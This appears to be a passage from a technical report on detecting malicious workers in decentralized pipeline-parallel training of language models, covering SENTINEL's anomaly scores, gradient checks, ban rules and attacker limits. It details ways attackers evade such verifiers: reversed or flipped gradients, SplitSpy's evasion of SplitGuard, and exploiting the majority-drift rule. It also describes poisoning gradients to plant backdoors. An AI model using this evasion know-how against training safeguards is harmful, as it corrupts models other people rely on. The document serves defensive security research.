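Researchers who look for unusual inputs or behaviour in trained models have tried several other tests, and a verifier could run them too. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how coordinates vary together, which most of SENTINEL's scores do not. If honest vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance of a vector $z$ is

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

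Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and both would pass any sensible check on the range of each coordinate. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20, respectively. The second is much larger because the two coordinates rarely move in opposite directions.

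The drawback is the size of $\Sigma$, which has 26 million entries for the 5,120 coordinates of Pluralis-8B. The verifier needs more than 5,120 honest samples before it can invert the matrix. A common variant first averages all the tokens of a passage into one vector. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example in which normal and abnormal sequences have the same mean, so the distance cannot tell them apart. A malicious worker could exploit this by adding a vector to one token and subtracting it from the next.

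The results on real language models are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted detectors to activations from easy, correctly answered questions and tested them on hard questions with both sets of names. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random faulty case a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama, the average AUROC on non-arithmetic tasks was always below 0.8 and often close to 0.5. Changing the detector would probably not have helped, since the Mahalanobis distance and a method based on nearby points tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with a correlation of 0.97.

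The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers. For each possible value $x$, it takes the shares of the two sets that lie below $x$, and its result is the largest gap between these shares. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the definition

$$D = \sup_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it handles only one coordinate at a time. With 5,120 coordinates and the usual 5% significance level, about 256 would fail by chance. The standard significance limit is also too strict here. With 4,096 tokens compared against a known distribution, the test rejects any gap above about 2 percentage points, and correctly computed activations from two passages on different subjects can easily differ by more.

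With small samples, the test has the opposite problem and can miss real differences. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applied it to a model's uncertainty about each token, for ten models on eight datasets. The median gap between the two kinds of output was 0.10. In samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens, the test found a significant difference 65% of the time. For some combinations of model and dataset, it did not reliably find one even with 10,000 tokens.

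Kernel two-sample tests compare all coordinates at once. They use a function $k(x,y)$ that is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. The best-known measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $m$ honest tokens $x_i$ and $n$ new tokens $y_j$, its estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

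The result is positive if tokens are on average more similar within each group than between the groups. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) points out that a threshold for finite samples is hard to derive from theory. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which looks for suspicious batches of user queries, avoids the problem by measuring how large the discrepancy normally gets between pairs of harmless batches. A verifier could do the same with messages from the warm-up and would need no examples of attacks.

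*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared several such tests on the internal activations of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. It used the difference between the tokens of an answer and those of the prompt to predict whether the model had made something up. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD and from 0.51 to 0.72 for Hotelling's test, a relative of the Mahalanobis distance that compares two means. The paper's own test, which counts how many honest points have another honest point as their nearest neighbour, reached 0.54 to 0.78. On artificial data, MMD and Hotelling's test were best at detecting a shifted mean, and the nearest-neighbour test was best at detecting a changed spread. The nearest-neighbour test's theoretical threshold gave the wrong false positive rate on real text, so it had to be recalibrated by shuffling the labels of the two samples.

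These experiments do not predict how well the tests would catch tampering. A model that hallucinates still computes its activations correctly, and random numbers in place of an activation should be far easier to detect. But the experiments give little reason to expect that a more sophisticated test would catch subtle changes that SENTINEL misses.

The next table compares what the tests would require for one 4,096-token passage in Pluralis-8B. The compute figures are rough calculations, relative to the forward pass of a stage with four layer blocks.

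| Test | What the verifier stores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL, without the sliced Wasserstein distance | One average array | About 0.001% |
| Mahalanobis distance, every token | Mean and inverse covariance matrix | 2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, passage average | The same, from over 5,120 passages | About 0.001% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, every coordinate | Sorted honest values for each coordinate | About 0.003% |
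| MMD | 4,096 honest tokens | 3% |

The computation needed for MMD grows with the square of the number of tokens. Comparing eight passages at once with an equally large honest sample would take 27% as much computation as the forward pass, though the verifier could test a random selection of tokens instead. All the stored data also go out of date as the weights change. Updating an average is easy, but the verifier would have to keep re-estimating and inverting a covariance matrix.

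### Testing compressed activations

Pluralis' networks send only an activation's coordinates within a small subspace, so the verifier has to test those. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, confine the layer outputs to this subspace, which has $k$ dimensions. The running total that a stage sends on also contains the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and its position at the start. Confining the token embeddings as well harmed the model, so they split each of these into a trainable part inside the subspace and a fixed part $T$, which every machine stores in advance. With $P$ for the position embeddings and $U_k$ for a matrix whose columns span the subspace, the sender transmits

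$$x_c = (x - P - T)\,U_k,$$

and the receiver recovers the activation exactly as $x = x_c U_k^\top + P + T$.

To add the right $T$, the receiver must know which token each row belongs to. In the version that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested, every row therefore has $k+1$ coordinates, and the last one identifies the fixed token embedding. They use only the first $k$ coordinates to compute the scores, because the last may vary a lot between batches.

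A worker could thus change only the last coordinate and pass every test, and the next stage would then add the wrong embeddings. The coordinate probably holds the token's number in the vocabulary. If so, no stage needs to change it, and the verifier can prevent this attack by requiring the number to be identical before and after each stage.

The subspace also moves, because Ramasinghe and colleagues adjust it slowly during training. After each adjustment, the old reference average is in outdated coordinates. The verifier can multiply the average by $U_{\text{old}}^\top U_{\text{new}}$ to convert it to the new coordinates, or wait a few dozen steps for the old values to fade.

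SENTINEL still reached an F1 of 92.8 against mixed attacks when messages were compressed 25-fold, but it detected none of the workers that added random noise to their activations. Changes of this kind also barely moved the scores in the toy model.

Short messages would also make the Mahalanobis distance much more practical. At 25-fold compression, the test model's 1,024 coordinates shrink to about 41, and the covariance matrix to fewer than 1,700 entries. A verifier could estimate that matrix from a single batch and use it to compute the distance for every token. This would add information about how coordinates vary together, which most of SENTINEL's scores lack.

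## What can be checked about the gradients that come back?

A stage updates its weights using the activation gradient it receives, so a false gradient leads to wrong updates. A checker can compare the gradient with past ones from the same stage, as SENTINEL does. It can also compare the gradients of similar examples, which should be alike. Or it can test the gradient against the forward computation, by making a small change to the input and checking whether the loss changes by about as much as the gradient implies.

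### Comparing with past gradients

SENTINEL's verifier keeps a reference average of each stage's gradients and computes the same four deviation scores as for activations. Only the settings differ. With $\beta = 0.8$ and eight replicas, the reference varies about as much as the mean of 72 independent messages, compared with 152 for activations. The limits start at three interquartile ranges from the median, instead of the 1.5 used for activations, and they can come as close as 5% of the median instead of 15%.

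This check failed against one of the simplest attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues made two of the eight workers at each attacked stage malicious and had them either flip every sign in their gradients or flip each one with a probability of 1%, 10% or 30%. On the web-text datasets C4 and FineWeb, the verifier caught none of them, for an F1 of 0. It did little better on OpenWebText, where F1 was 14.0 for 1% flips, 4.7 for 10% flips, and 0 for the other two attacks. The precision and recall for 1% flips imply that the verifier caught 4 of 24 attackers and wrongly accused 29 honest workers. By the same calculation, it caught one attacker and wrongly accused 18 honest workers for 10% flips.

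The table gives the validation loss with the check switched on.

| Attack on gradients | C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.819 | 3.818 | 3.773 |
| All signs reversed | 3.893 | 3.888 | 3.847 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 3.990 | 3.989 | 3.990 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 3.982 | 3.990 | 3.967 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 3.944 | 3.941 | 3.901 |

Switching off the check changed these losses by at most 0.033, and sometimes lowered them. Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect of undetected attacks "negligible", but that seems too generous. Without an attack, their 1.2-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.723 on C4, 0.096 lower than the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the table. The undetected attacks on C4 raised the loss by between 0.074 and 0.171, so the worst of them raised it by more than doubling the model's size lowered it. The comparison is rough, because the larger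 model has 8 layers instead of 16 and trained on batches of 80 passages instead of 96.

Oddly, the harm also does not rise with the flip rate. On all three datasets, flipping 1% of the signs did more damage than flipping 30% or reversing all of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the error bars were at most 0.008 when the team repeated two other attacks with five random seeds. The paper does not explain the pattern. Reversal may be milder than random flipping because two reversals in the same pipeline cancel out, while random errors accumulate, but that doesn't explain why flipping 1% should be worse than flipping 30%.

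### Why the verifier missed reversed gradients

The checks probably missed these cases because an honest gradient is almost uncorrelated with the reference average, though this is an inference from the results. The normalised Euclidean distance illustrates the problem. It equals $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the gradient and the reference. Reversing the gradient turns $\rho$ into $-\rho$ and raises the score by $4\rho$, which is small when $\rho$ is near zero. Flipping a random share $p$ of the signs multiplies $\rho$ by about $1-2p$. The table shows the scores for a weak and a strong correlation.

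| Gradient sent | Score if $\rho = 0.02$ | Score if $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.96 | 0.40 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 1.961 | 0.43 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 1.968 | 0.72 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 1.984 | 1.36 |
| All signs reversed | 2.04 | 3.60 |

Reversal would be obvious if the correlation were strong, but with a weak correlation it changes the score by only 4%. The verifier always sets its limits at least 5% from the median, which here means 1.86 and 2.06, so it would accept every gradient in the middle column even if honest scores never varied.

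The other three scores don't help detect reversal. For normally distributed values with $\rho = 0.02$, reversal moves the sign flip ratio only from 49.4% to 50.6%. The mean absolute difference and the sliced Wasserstein distance depend mostly on the size and spread of the values, which reversal doesn't change.

The correlation is likely to be weak because gradients tend to cancel when averaged over many tokens. At the model's output, the gradient for one token is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. If "the" is the next token 5% of the time, a model that has learned this gives "the" a probability of 5% on average, so the entries for "the" average out to zero. The same happens for every other token, and models learn word frequencies early in training. Earlier stages transform these gradients in ways that depend on the text,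 so the cancellation won't be exact there, but the reference probably still contains little except what didn't cancel in recent batches.

The verifier reliably caught workers that sent old gradients, even after short delays, which fits this explanation less well. A gradient from the previous step would stand out because the reference still contains it. Even if all gradients were otherwise unrelated, its correlation with the reference would be about 0.21, which would lower the score to 1.58. But after 100 steps, a gradient's weight in the reference is practically zero, and the verifier caught those gradients too. Perhaps the size of the gradients had changed by then.

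### Comparing with the forward computation

The forward computation gives a much stricter test. Let $h$ be the input of a stage and $f(h)$ its output. The Jacobian $J$ is the table that lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes. If the stage receives the gradient $g_{\text{out}}$ from the next stage, the chain rule says that it must send back

$$g_{\text{in}} = J^\top g_{\text{out}}.$$

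The full Jacobian is far too large to compute, but the checker doesn't need it. For any direction $v$ and a small number $\epsilon$,

$$g_{\text{in}}\cdot v = g_{\text{out}}\cdot Jv \approx g_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{f(h+\epsilon v)-f(h)}{\epsilon}.$$

The left side is the prediction from the returned gradient, and the right side is the result of running the stage on a slightly different input. Programmers have long used this identity to find errors in gradient code. Dolatabadi and colleagues use the same chain rule in their convergence proof, but not as a check.

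Take a stage with two inputs and two outputs, where

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_{\text{out}} = (1, -1).$$

The correct gradient to send back is $(1, -3)$. If the checker raises the first input by 0.01, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.01. The outputs change by 0.02 and 0.01, and the dot product of these changes with $g_{\text{out}}$ is $0.02 - 0.01 = 0.01$, as predicted. If the worker had sent the reversed gradient $(-1, 3)$, the prediction would have been −0.01.

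Reversing the gradient gives a reading with the wrong sign whatever direction the checker picks. Random sign flips are only slightly harder to detect. If a worker flips 1% of the signs, the error has about 20% of the gradient's length, since each flip changes an entry by twice its size. The mismatch in a random direction is then typically 20% of the usual reading, so a check with a tolerance of 5% would catch about four in five such gradients with a single direction.

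Each direction checked takes one extra forward pass through the stage, because the output $f(h)$ is already available from training. Using $f(h+\epsilon v)$ and $f(h-\epsilon v)$ is more accurate but takes two extra passes. A normal training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, since the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward one. Checking one direction with a single extra pass thus adds a third to the compute for that step, or 0.7% overall if the checker tests one step in fifty. Recomputing the returned gradient in full would take only about as much compute as two forward passes, so the check uses half as much at best.

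Unlike the purely statistical checks, this test also requires somebody to run the stage's layers again. Another replica could run them, although its weights will differ slightly between averagings. The verifier could instead send $h+\epsilon v$ to the suspect as if it were a new batch. If the worker falsifies only its gradients, its own forward pass would reveal the false gradients, unless it noticed that the input was nearly identical to an earlier one. The 16-bit formats common in training keep only two to four significant digits, so a small change disappears in rounding, while a large one makes the approximation invalid. The checked passes would probably have to run at higher precision.

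A perfect match shows only that the worker correctly transformed the gradient it received, which may already have been false. The chain of checks therefore needs an honest last stage. *Zorro* describes a system where clients hold both the first and the last layers of a model. Since the gradients start at the clients, a malicious client can send poisoned ones and plant a backdoor. The test also doesn't cover whether a worker that returns the correct gradient updates its own weights correctly.

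### Comparing similar examples

Most research on testing returned gradients comes from split learning, in which a client with private data, such as a hospital, runs the first few layers of a model and a server runs the rest. The client sends its activations to the server, usually with the correct labels, and gets gradients back. Like stage 1 of a pipeline, the client lacks the later layers and the computing power it would need to verify the gradients.

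In a feature-space hijacking attack, the server ignores the agreed task. It trains an encoder and a decoder on public data, and sends gradients that push the client's layers to imitate the encoder. It can then reconstruct the private images by applying the decoder to the client's activations. Stolen data is a minor concern when a language model trains on public text, but a malicious stage could also replace the real gradients with gradients for its own objective.

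The defences exploit the fact that the hijacker's gradients don't depend on the labels. In *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), the client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. The client doesn't update its weights on these fake batches, but it keeps the gradients. If the server is honest, the fake gradients should be larger than the regular ones and point in a different direction, whereas there should be no difference if the server is hijacking the training.

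The client compares the fake gradients $F$ with the regular gradients $R$, and also compares two random halves of the regular gradients, $R_1$ and $R_2$. With $\theta$ for the angle between two sets and $d$ for the difference in their average length, it computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R)-\theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R)+d(R_1,R_2)+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A sigmoid function then turns $7S$ into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the angles are 1.5 and 0.5 radians and the differences in length are 2 and 0.1. Then $S$ is 1.4 and the score is almost exactly 1. If fake and regular gradients are alike, $S$ is 0 and the score is 0.5.

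Erdoğan and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, with one batch in ten fake and an alarm threshold of 0.9. They ran the first pass through the data 100 times with an honest server and 100 times with a hijacker. The client detected every attack. The table shows how often it also flagged the honest server.

| Alarm rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
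| Latest score is too low | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| Average of last 10 scores is too low | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% |
| Average of last 20 scores is too low | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% |
| Most groups of five scores are too low | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |

False alarms rise as the datasets become harder from left to right, because random labels make less difference to a model that is often wrong. The angle between fake and regular gradients exceeded the angle between two regular sets by about 60 degrees on MNIST, but only by about 10 degrees on the CIFAR datasets. The most cautious rule needed 55% to 70% of the first pass to detect an attack. The method increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds per pass.

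They also considered a simpler test, in which the client trains a small classifier on its own activations to see whether they are still useful for the task. It didn't work, because the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same with an honest server (28.3%) as with a server that trained on random labels (28.9%).

### How attackers got past SplitGuard

Two years later, *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a server can evade SplitGuard. In the SplitSpy attack, the server also trains an honest model for the agreed task and sorts the examples by how badly this model predicts their labels. The worst 10% to 40% are probably fake, so the server returns honest gradients for them and hijacking gradients for the rest. SplitGuard's scores were then indistinguishable from those of honest training. The stolen images had a mean squared error of 0.15 to 0.18,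 about the same as without a defence. When SplitGuard stopped the ordinary attack, the error was 0.53.

Fu and colleagues therefore proposed the Gradients Scrutinizer, which compares the gradients within a batch. It adds nothing to the training data, so the server has nothing to recognise. If a classifier gives ten classes equal probability, its output gradient is −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. Two examples with the same label then have identical gradients, with a cosine similarity of 1, while two with different labels have a similarity of −0.11. This difference is smaller in earlier layers, but it should be absent from a hijacker's gradients.

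The client's detection score combines how much more similar same-label pairs are on average than different-label pairs, how far the ranges of the two kinds of pairs overlap, and how smoothly both averages change over time. Smoothness helps because hijacking tends to be less stable than ordinary training. Fu and colleagues chose all the settings on Fashion-MNIST and reused them on four other image datasets. The client began scoring at step 50 and detected the ordinary attack at step 59 on all four, before the server could reconstruct anything meaningful. The separation was weaker with batches of 16 examples and on an uneven version of MNIST.

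Fu and colleagues also tried four ways to evade their own test:

- The server mixed 80% honest gradients with 20% hijacking gradients.
- It alternated between ten honest steps and ten hijacking steps.
- It made the hijacking objective depend on the labels.
- It gave the labels to its encoder and decoder as well.

The client caught all four attacks. The mixture of honest and hijacking gradients looked honest at first on two datasets, but honest gradients shrink as the model learns the task, so the hijacking part came to dominate. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the method "robust against evasion". That is a strong claim to base on four attacks by the defence's own designers, especially since SplitGuard had also passed its designers' test against mixed objectives.

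*SplitOut* (2023) uses a standard outlier detector instead. It criticises SplitGuard for needing many hand-chosen settings and for interfering with training in a way an attacker might notice. The client first computes some honest gradients itself, which takes extra computing power. It then applies the local outlier factor, which flags a new gradient if other points surround it much less closely than they surround its nearest neighbours. The method detected the known attacks almost perfectly, but the honest examples can become outdated as training continues.

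### What would carry over to language models

In a language model, the next token serves as the label. If 200 of the 4,096 tokens in a passage are followed by "the", they form about 20,000 same-label pairs. The verifier would need to know the next tokens, which an operator that runs the last stage already has. That operator could also create fake batches by scoring the predictions for one text against the words of another. A middle worker sees neither the labels nor the final predictions, so it couldn't pick out the fakes as SplitSpy does, but it might notice that the incoming gradients were larger than usual. At SplitGuard's rate, though, fake batches would take up a tenth of the training, and its false alarms on CIFAR-100 are a bad sign for a task with tens of thousands of possible labels.

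A bigger problem is that neither SplitGuard nor the Gradients Scrutinizer would catch a worker that reverses all its gradients. Reversing two vectors changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them, so every measurement stays the same. These defences are designed to detect a server that ignores the labels, but a reversed gradient depends on the labels as much as a correct one does. Random sign flips would be easier to detect, at least at high rates, because flipping a fraction $p$ of the signs multiplies the similarity between two gradients by about $(1-2p)^2$. This factor is 0.96 for 1% flips, 0.64 for 10% and 0.16 for 30%.

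An outlier detector has a similar weakness. Two gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.02 are 1.40 apart, and reversing one of them increases the distance only to 1.43. When nearly all gradients are this far apart, a reversed one isn't unusually far from the others. Honest examples would be easier to get than in split learning, since an operator like Pluralis has its own workers in every stage.

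A verifier could probably catch reversal by keeping a separate reference for each common next token. It would average a worker's gradients over all tokens followed by "the" and compare the result with the same average from other replicas. These gradients share a push towards predicting "the", which doesn't cancel out. Suppose any two of them have a correlation of only 0.02. If each average covers 200 tokens, the correlation between two replicas' averages is

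$$\rho = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98/200} \approx 0.80.$$

At that value, reversal moves the normalised distance from 0.4 to 3.6. None of these studies tested such a reference, and the correlation of 0.02 is only an assumption. The reference also wouldn't help against 1% flips, because averaging removes random flips along with other noise and leaves $\rho$ at about 0.80. Of the tests described here, only the comparison with the forward computation is likely to catch those flips.

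## How does a checker avoid blaming honest workers?

A statistical check tests a message, but any punishment falls on the worker that sent it. In a pipeline, this can punish the wrong worker, because an honest worker that receives a corrupted activation will compute on it correctly and still send an abnormal output.

Suppose the model has sixteen stages, and replica 5 of stage 4 sends an array of zeros. In a fixed grid, replica 5 of every later stage computes on the result, so eleven honest workers, in stages 5 to 15, also send activations that look wrong. The gradients that come back are wrong at every stage, including the three before the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. If each verifier only counted the abnormal messages it saw, a few such batches would get the whole pipeline banned.

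### Marking the batch as tainted

SENTINEL holds only the first worker that fails the check responsible. When a verifier flags an activation, three things happen:

1. The verifier tells the verifiers further along that the batch is tainted. They don't hold abnormal messages from that batch against the senders, and they leave them out of their reference averages and stored scores.
2. It still passes the activation on, and the later stages compute on it as usual, so that the attacker sees no change.
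3. On the way back, the verifiers replace the real gradients in that pipeline with each stage's stored average gradient.

A flagged gradient has the same effect on the earlier stages, which would otherwise have used it.

The stored average probably doesn't hide from a worker that a verifier has flagged its batch. Honest gradients seem largely unrelated to each other, and an average of 72 unrelated gradients is only about 12% as long as a single one. A worker could therefore detect the flag by measuring the length of its incoming gradients.

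The replacement may also do some harm. A layer's weight update depends on both the activation that entered the layer and the gradient that came back, so the later stages compute their updates from a stored gradient and a corrupted activation. A gradient of zeros would give no update. Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided zeros in the fixed grid because zeros would stall training in the affected pipeline, but in SWARM they switched to zeros and found training more stable.

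A bigger weakness is that tainting only works if the first verifier detects the problem. Suppose verifiers flag any score more than 15% from the median, and an attacker shifts its score by 10%. If each later stage enlarges the shift by a fifth, it grows to 12%, 14.4% and then 17.3%. No verifier has marked the batch as tainted by then, so the third verifier after the attacker's flags an honest worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow this way.

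### The honest warm-up

Verifiers need a baseline from honest workers before they can flag dishonest ones. In the main experiments, only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, while the verifiers built their reference averages and recorded normal scores. When Dolatabadi and colleagues switched the check on earlier, it still caught the attackers but also flagged many honest workers, because training is volatile at the start. Precision levelled off after about 1,000 steps.

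They describe how this could work in a deployment with a 40-stage model. The operator first trains on a single pipeline of 40 machines of its own, then lets volunteers add seven more replicas, for 320 machines in total. With only one pipeline, each stage produces one message per step, so a window of 100 steps holds 100 scores from one machine instead of 800 from eight. Those scores can't show how much honest machines differ from each other, so the limits might be too tight for the first volunteers. This would be less of a problem for an operator with several machines in each stage, as Pluralis had in its 8B run.

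### Five violations and a ban

The verifier keeps a violation counter for each worker, so a single flag usually doesn't lead to a ban. It adds one to the counter for each flag and subtracts one after 100 clean steps in a row. If the counter reaches five, it bans the worker permanently. It bans a worker immediately for a deviation about 100 times beyond the threshold.

The last rule is slightly ambiguous, so the calculation below assumes that each further reduction takes another 100 clean steps. It also assumes that an honest worker fails each check with the same probability $p$, independently of earlier steps. The probability of 100 clean steps is then $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 0.37 for $p = 1\%$. The counter's next move is therefore up with probability 0.63 and down with probability 0.37. Over 1,000 steps, an honest worker collects about ten violations and has about six removed.

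| False positive rate per step | Probability of 100 clean steps | Average time until an honest worker's ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 | 280 steps |
| 1% | 0.37 | 880 steps |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 6,200 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 10 million steps |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1 trillion steps |

The counter tends to rise if the rate is above 0.69%, because 100 clean steps in a row are then less likely than not. Even if the rule is read more generously, so that every clean step after the hundredth lowers the counter by one, a worker with a 1% rate would still last only about 1,500 steps.

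The rate in the table covers everything a worker sends in one step. If its activation and its gradient each have a 1% chance of failing the check, the 2% row applies.

Even when false flags don't lead to a ban, they waste work, because the verifiers discard and replace the real gradients of every flagged batch. If thirteen stages each send one activation and one gradient, and each message has a 1% chance of a false flag, 23% of honest batches are lost. If the chance is 0.01%, 0.3% are lost. Dolatabadi and colleagues saw no effect of these replacements on their loss curves, which suggests that false flags were rare.

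Their results on bans also support this. For the grid with sixteen stages and sixteen replicas, they set a target false positive rate of 1% for each score. If the real rate had been 1%, the verifiers would have banned nearly all of the 130 honest workers in the monitored stages during the 4,000 steps after the warm-up. But in six of the eight attacks they tried on this grid, the verifiers banned no honest workers. They also ran the check without attackers on three datasets, with eight replicas per stage, and it banned nobody.

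The real rate can be lower than the target because the limits must stay a minimum distance from the median. On the larger grid, this minimum was 25% of the median for activations. If honest scores are always closer to the median than that, no honest activation fails, whatever the target. On the smaller grid, the targets were also too low to measure with a window of 800 scores, which pushed the limits further out. These effects evidently outweighed the opposite bias, which comes from leaving flagged messages out of the window.

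The table's figure of a trillion steps holds only if false alarms are independent, and real ones are unlikely to be. An honest worker may have a GPU that rounds differently, a copy of the weights that has drifted from the others, or a run of unusual text. Any of these could make it fail five steps in a row, and the verifier would then ban it even if false alarms were very rare overall.

### When most of a stage looks abnormal

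Sometimes the activations of a whole stage change for innocent reasons, such as a shift in the data or in how the model processes it. So if SENTINEL's verifier flags more than half of a stage's remaining workers in the same step, it treats the change as natural drift, clears the tainted list and lets the new messages into the reference average.

The published pseudocode doesn't fully do this, because it raises the counters and issues bans before applying the majority rule, which doesn't undo them. If drift made every worker fail for five steps in a row, the verifier would ban the entire stage. The actual software may handle this differently, since training continues normally according to the paper.

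Banning workers before counting those that remain also matters during attacks. Suppose three of eight workers attack together and reach five violations in the same step. The pseudocode bans them, then compares the three flags with half of the five remaining workers. Three is more than 2.5, so it treats the violations as natural drift and accepts the three corrupted messages. This may be one reason coordinated attacks caused more false accusations. In an experiment with three attackers among eight workers per stage, the check held up as long as no more than 60% of the attackers acted together. Above that, false positives rose sharply.

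Even with the order corrected, the rule fails if attackers control more than half of the workers in a stage, because the verifier would then treat their attack as drift and adapt to it.

### How many attackers can a random draw tolerate?

An operator doesn't know which workers are malicious, so it can't spread them evenly over the stages. It can only assign workers at random and hope that no stage gets too many. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if $b$ malicious workers are assigned at random to $p$ stages with $d$ replicas each, every stage has fewer than $d/2$ of them with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, as long as

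$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}.$$

The main experiments use 16 stages with 8 replicas each. With an allowed failure probability of 5%, the right side is $64 - 77$, which is negative, so the bound doesn't permit any malicious workers. With 16 replicas per stage, it is $128 - 109$, which permits 19 malicious workers out of 256.

The bound is very cautious, because the inequality behind the proof overestimates the risk in small groups. Counting the possible assignments directly gives higher limits:

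| Replicas per stage | Workers in total | Malicious workers permitted by the bound | Permitted by direct counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0 | 12 |
| 16 | 256 | 19 | 47 |

Twelve attackers out of 128 workers is 9%, below the 25% or 37.5% in the experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues put two or three attackers in each group of eight, so nearly all their tests had an honest majority by design. With random assignment, if each worker had a 25% chance of being malicious, attackers would make up at least half of some stage 86% of the time, rising to 99.9% of the time if the chance were 37.5%.

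The operator can improve these odds by running some of the workers itself. In Pluralis-8B, a middle stage had around fifteen workers, and Pluralis ran four of them. Attackers would have needed to control eight of the other eleven. If 37.5% of the contributors were malicious, attackers would succeed in about 2% of such stages, compared with 35% of stages made up of eight outside contributors.

### What random routing changes

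In a fixed grid, an undetected attacker can corrupt only its own pipeline. At worst, the verifiers wrongly ban the honest workers in that pipeline. In SWARM, trainers send each batch to whichever worker is available, so an attacker's output can reach every worker in the next stage.

The attacker also reaches every trainer. If a stage has eight equally busy workers, a trainer has a 93% chance of using any given worker within 20 batches. Each trainer keeps its own reference averages, and if it accepts the attacker's messages, an eighth of its average for that stage comes from the attacker. One attacker would therefore distort the averages of all 32 trainers in the SWARM experiment in a similar way. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the trainers could then flag all the honest workers in a stage.

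The trainers share one violation counter per worker through a common table, so five false flags from five different trainers are enough to ban a worker. The counter can also fill faster than in the fixed grid. In the SWARM experiment, each worker handled about 16 small batches per weight update. If each batch had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the worker would be falsely flagged at least once in 1.6% of updates. If 100 clean steps mean 100 clean updates, the counter would tend to rise. The majority rule is also harder to apply, because a trainer sees one worker's message at a time and would have to pool its flags with those of other trainers.

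None of this caused false bans in the two SWARM runs with attackers (100% precision), although the check missed a quarter of the attackers in one run and a third in the other. The runs lasted only 2,500 steps, so they provide little evidence about slow distortion of the averages.

### Judging workers by the loss

Random routing also lets a checker identify attackers from training losses. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways) for a network in which strangers earn cryptocurrency by training a model in stages. A coordinator sends each sample along a random route with one worker per stage, and records the route and the final loss. It then averages the losses of all the samples each worker handled, and treats workers with unusually high averages as suspects.

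Quinque and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with five stages of five workers each. They drew losses at random instead of training a model. The losses had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and both figures were 10% higher if the route included an attacker. The attackers stood out clearly, and honest workers in the same stage as an attacker looked better than average.

When there is a single attacker, its samples average 4.95. Honest workers in the same stage never share a sample with it, so they average 4.50. Workers in the other stages share a fifth of their samples with it and average 4.59. The cascading effect does them little harm because the attacker's damage is spread evenly over all of them. This comparison would be useless in a fixed grid, where the same workers always appear together.

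CLASP also doesn't need an honest majority. If three of the five workers in a stage are attackers, they average 4.95 and the two honest ones 4.50, so the attackers are easy to identify. But if all five cheat, every route is equally bad and the method can't find the stage at fault.

The attacker in the simulation is easy to find because it raises the loss by 10%. About six samples per worker are enough to put it about four standard errors above the workers in other stages. If the attack raised the loss by only 0.1%, the same confidence would take about 50,000 samples per worker. An attacker that falsifies only gradients would be even harder to find, because its activations and the loss on its samples are correct. The damage appears later, in the weights of earlier stages, and affects everyone who uses those weights.

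Quinque and colleagues assume that nobody can falsify the recorded losses and that workers in different stages don't cooperate. To verify the losses, they suggest either spot checks or having the last stage submit its most likely predictions so that validators can recompute the loss.

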